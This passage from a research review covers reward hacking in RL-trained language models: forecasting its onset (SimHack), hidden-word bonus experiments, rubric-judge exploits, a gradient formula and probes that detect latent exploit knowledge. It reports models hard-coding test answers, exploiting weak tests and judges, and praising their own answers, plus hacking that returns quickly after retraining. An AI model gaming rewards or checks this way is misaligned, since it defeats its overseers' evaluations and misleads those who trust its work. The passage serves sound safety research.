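Sampling from the base model cannot give these numbers. Deng and colleagues fitted them to ten complete RL runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, using samples from that model for the starting rates.

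### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of the eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times. They repeatedly split those ten runs in half, treated one half as the truth, and compared how well SimHack and the other five real runs predicted it.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss on the 20th percentile of onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |
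| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulator can beat real training mainly because five real runs are a noisy sample, while SimHack generates 100 simulated runs per recipe. The test also limits how accurate any forecast can look. The average of all ten real runs is exactly midway between the averages of the two halves, so it differs from each by half the gap between them. This holds only roughly for medians, but it suggests that even a forecast equal to the median of all ten runs would have an error of about 12%. SimHack is therefore about as accurate as this test can detect.

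Of the eight recipes, the one with the lowest learning rate was too easy to predict. Both methods had zero error on it, probably because hacking never reached 50%. In such cases, the paper records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

The 20th percentile of onset matters to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over, because four fifths of runs reach onset later than that. The two methods nearly tied on this measure, with SimHack doing better on four of the remaining seven recipes and the real runs on three. SimHack is more convincing for ranking recipes and estimating a typical onset than for setting a safe stopping point.

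Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose prompt orders. They designed several orders by hand and trained with the four that looked best in simulation. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of correct, honest programs before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They didn't train with any hand-designed orders that SimHack had ranked poorly, so part of the gain may come from the designs themselves.

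The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method can save compute overall if it avoids at least three of the larger runs. But it needs reference runs on the same problems, with the same loophole, and a detector that labels the hacks. A developer who has only a base model and a reward, or who doesn't yet know what the loophole is, can't use it.

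### Competition from the real task

How quickly hacking spreads also depends on how much reward the model can still gain without hacking. Prime Intellect, which sells computing and training services, studied this in the same experiments that rewarded hidden words. This time the Llama model wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. It was rewarded both for following the rules and for including the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned.

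| How the rules were scored | Score for following the rules | Steps until half the hidden reward was earned |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking came fastest when the model had nothing left to gain from the real task, because the task was either impossible or already solved. It came later when the model could still improve steadily. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between two gradients, the directions in which each part of the reward pushes the model's weights.

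The company also banned the letter "v", which should have discouraged "silver". Hacking increased instead, apparently because avoiding the many ordinary words that contain a "v" made it harder to improve on the real task. Telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals also brought hacking forward, from step 64 to step 41.

Each setting has only one step count, and SimHack runs with identical recipes can differ substantially, so small gaps such as 47 versus 51 steps mean little. The experiment is also deliberately artificial. Still, the gap between 38 and 77 steps came from changing only how the honest part of the task was scored.

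Prime Intellect's results on easy tasks seem to contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, whose policies never exploited a judge on easy problems, but the two experiments used different rewards. With a pass/fail judge, a correct answer already earns full reward, so an exploit can't increase it. Prime Intellect rewarded the hidden word on top of the task score, so a model that had mastered the task could still earn more by using the word.

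In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also added bonuses to a task score. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge, and in each run the bonus rewarded one feature, such as particular words or the model's praise of its own answer. Hacking, as they define it, began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never began in the other two.

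Wang and colleagues explain the spread in onset times by how often the rewarded feature appeared in good answers, compared with bad ones, early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took over only after more than 450 steps on both datasets. Features that were about equally common in good and bad answers took over within about 120 steps. Across the six runs with hacking, the rank correlation between a feature's association with good answers and the onset of hacking was −0.83. A base-model sample with quality labels might reveal some of this association before training, but they measured it over the first 60 training steps, and six runs is a small sample.

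### Two models with the same outputs can train differently

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason why output frequencies aren't enough. They consider a pass/fail checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that it accepts, q the share of accepted answers that are hacks, and z the log-odds of q. Under an idealized, noise-free form of RL, z changes at the rate

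$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The vectors $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in weight space that most increase the probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The second term grows with the share of hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself.

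When hacks are very rare, q is close to zero and the first term usually determines whether their share grows. Labeled samples can be used to estimate p and q but not the three directions, so two models with identical output frequencies could change in opposite ways. An auditor with access to the weights could estimate the directions at the start, though they change during training. The formula also leaves out the group normalization in GRPO, so it explains why forecasts from samples can fail but does not predict when hacking will begin.

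An experiment with a larger model shows how much training can change a policy while its outputs still look harmless. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on programming problems with an incomplete test suite and three ways to cheat. They call the ability they measured PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect).

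At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the weak tests but failed the real ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and what mechanism could explain the mismatch. Two other language models graded the replies. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three replies got a high grade.

The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and the hacking rate reached a sustained 25% about 40 steps later. The score also helped predict hacking among checkpoints whose outward behavior was similar. The table covers only checkpoints at which the model hacked less than 5% of the time.

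| PRIME score at the checkpoint | Hacking rate 20 steps later |
|---|---|
| Low | 5% |
| Middle | 18% |
| High | 37% |

In another test, Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking 40% of the time and switched it to a reward based on the full tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the weak tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level from the original starting point. The return was faster partly because hacking restarted at 3% instead of near zero. But samples from the retrained model would have been mostly honest, with little sign of how quickly hacking could return.

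The probes have limits as a forecasting tool. They give warning of hacking during a run, whereas SimHack forecasts it before the run begins. Their questions also suggest to the model that its evaluator may be flawed, and experimenters need examples of the exploits to ask about. Across models, a higher score didn't always mean more hacking. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored highest of the models compared, at 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

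### Whether exposure and recipe effects conflict

In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exposure before training predicted which exploit appeared first in every main run that had one. In the SimHack results, samples from the starting model don't determine when hacking takes over. The two findings are compatible if exposure predicts which exploit appears first within a run, while the training recipe determines how quickly all of them develop.

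Some recipe changes should not affect the ranking of exploits. Doubling the number of answers per step doubles how often each exploit is sampled, and a higher learning rate should speed up all the exploits together. Prompt order could change the ranking, because some exploits may be common only on certain problems, and the problems that come first could then determine which exploit wins. Problem difficulty can change it too, since an exploit gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer.

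The best direct evidence for this reconciliation comes from the six runs in which Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns. This change to the fine-tuning data made hacking begin early but did not change the order of the exploits, and the predicted one still won. The winning exploits had collected rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting exposure before taking off, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs.

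Researchers should therefore use exposure to rank exploits. Any onset step predicted from it applies only to the training recipe used for the fit, as the hidden-word runs showed.

Neither group tested whether the same exploit comes first under different training recipes. Lyu and colleagues had 14 competing patterns but kept the policy, learning rate, batch size and algorithm fixed. Deng and colleagues varied the recipe but had only one loophole per environment and counted all hacks together. A direct test would put several exploits in one environment and train under many recipes.

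One result seems to conflict with the expectation that patterns with higher exposure spread first. In the SimHack environment with visible examples, many of the wrong programs that passed the weak check were ordinary failed attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. One hard-coded program returned the three answers printed in the prompt and zero for every other input. If ordinary mistakes count as a single pattern, they had higher exposure than hard-coding.

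Exploits in programming problems may not follow a single pattern. A bug in a program for coloring a grid doesn't help with a problem about strings, while hard-coding the examples works on almost any problem. When Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by how strongly hacking on them spread to others, the top three all involved shortcuts or hard-coding. An auditor therefore has to decide which programs count as the same exploit before calculating exposure, and a poor grouping could give the wrong ranking. Lyu and colleagues avoided this difficulty because each of their exploits was a fixed text or a close equivalent.

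Hard-coding may also have overtaken a behavior that spread earlier. It passes the example tests almost every time, while a failed honest attempt passes only sometimes, and in the experiments with judges, exploits that were accepted more often overtook the first one. Deng and colleagues report which behavior dominated in the end, so their results don't show whether it also spread first.
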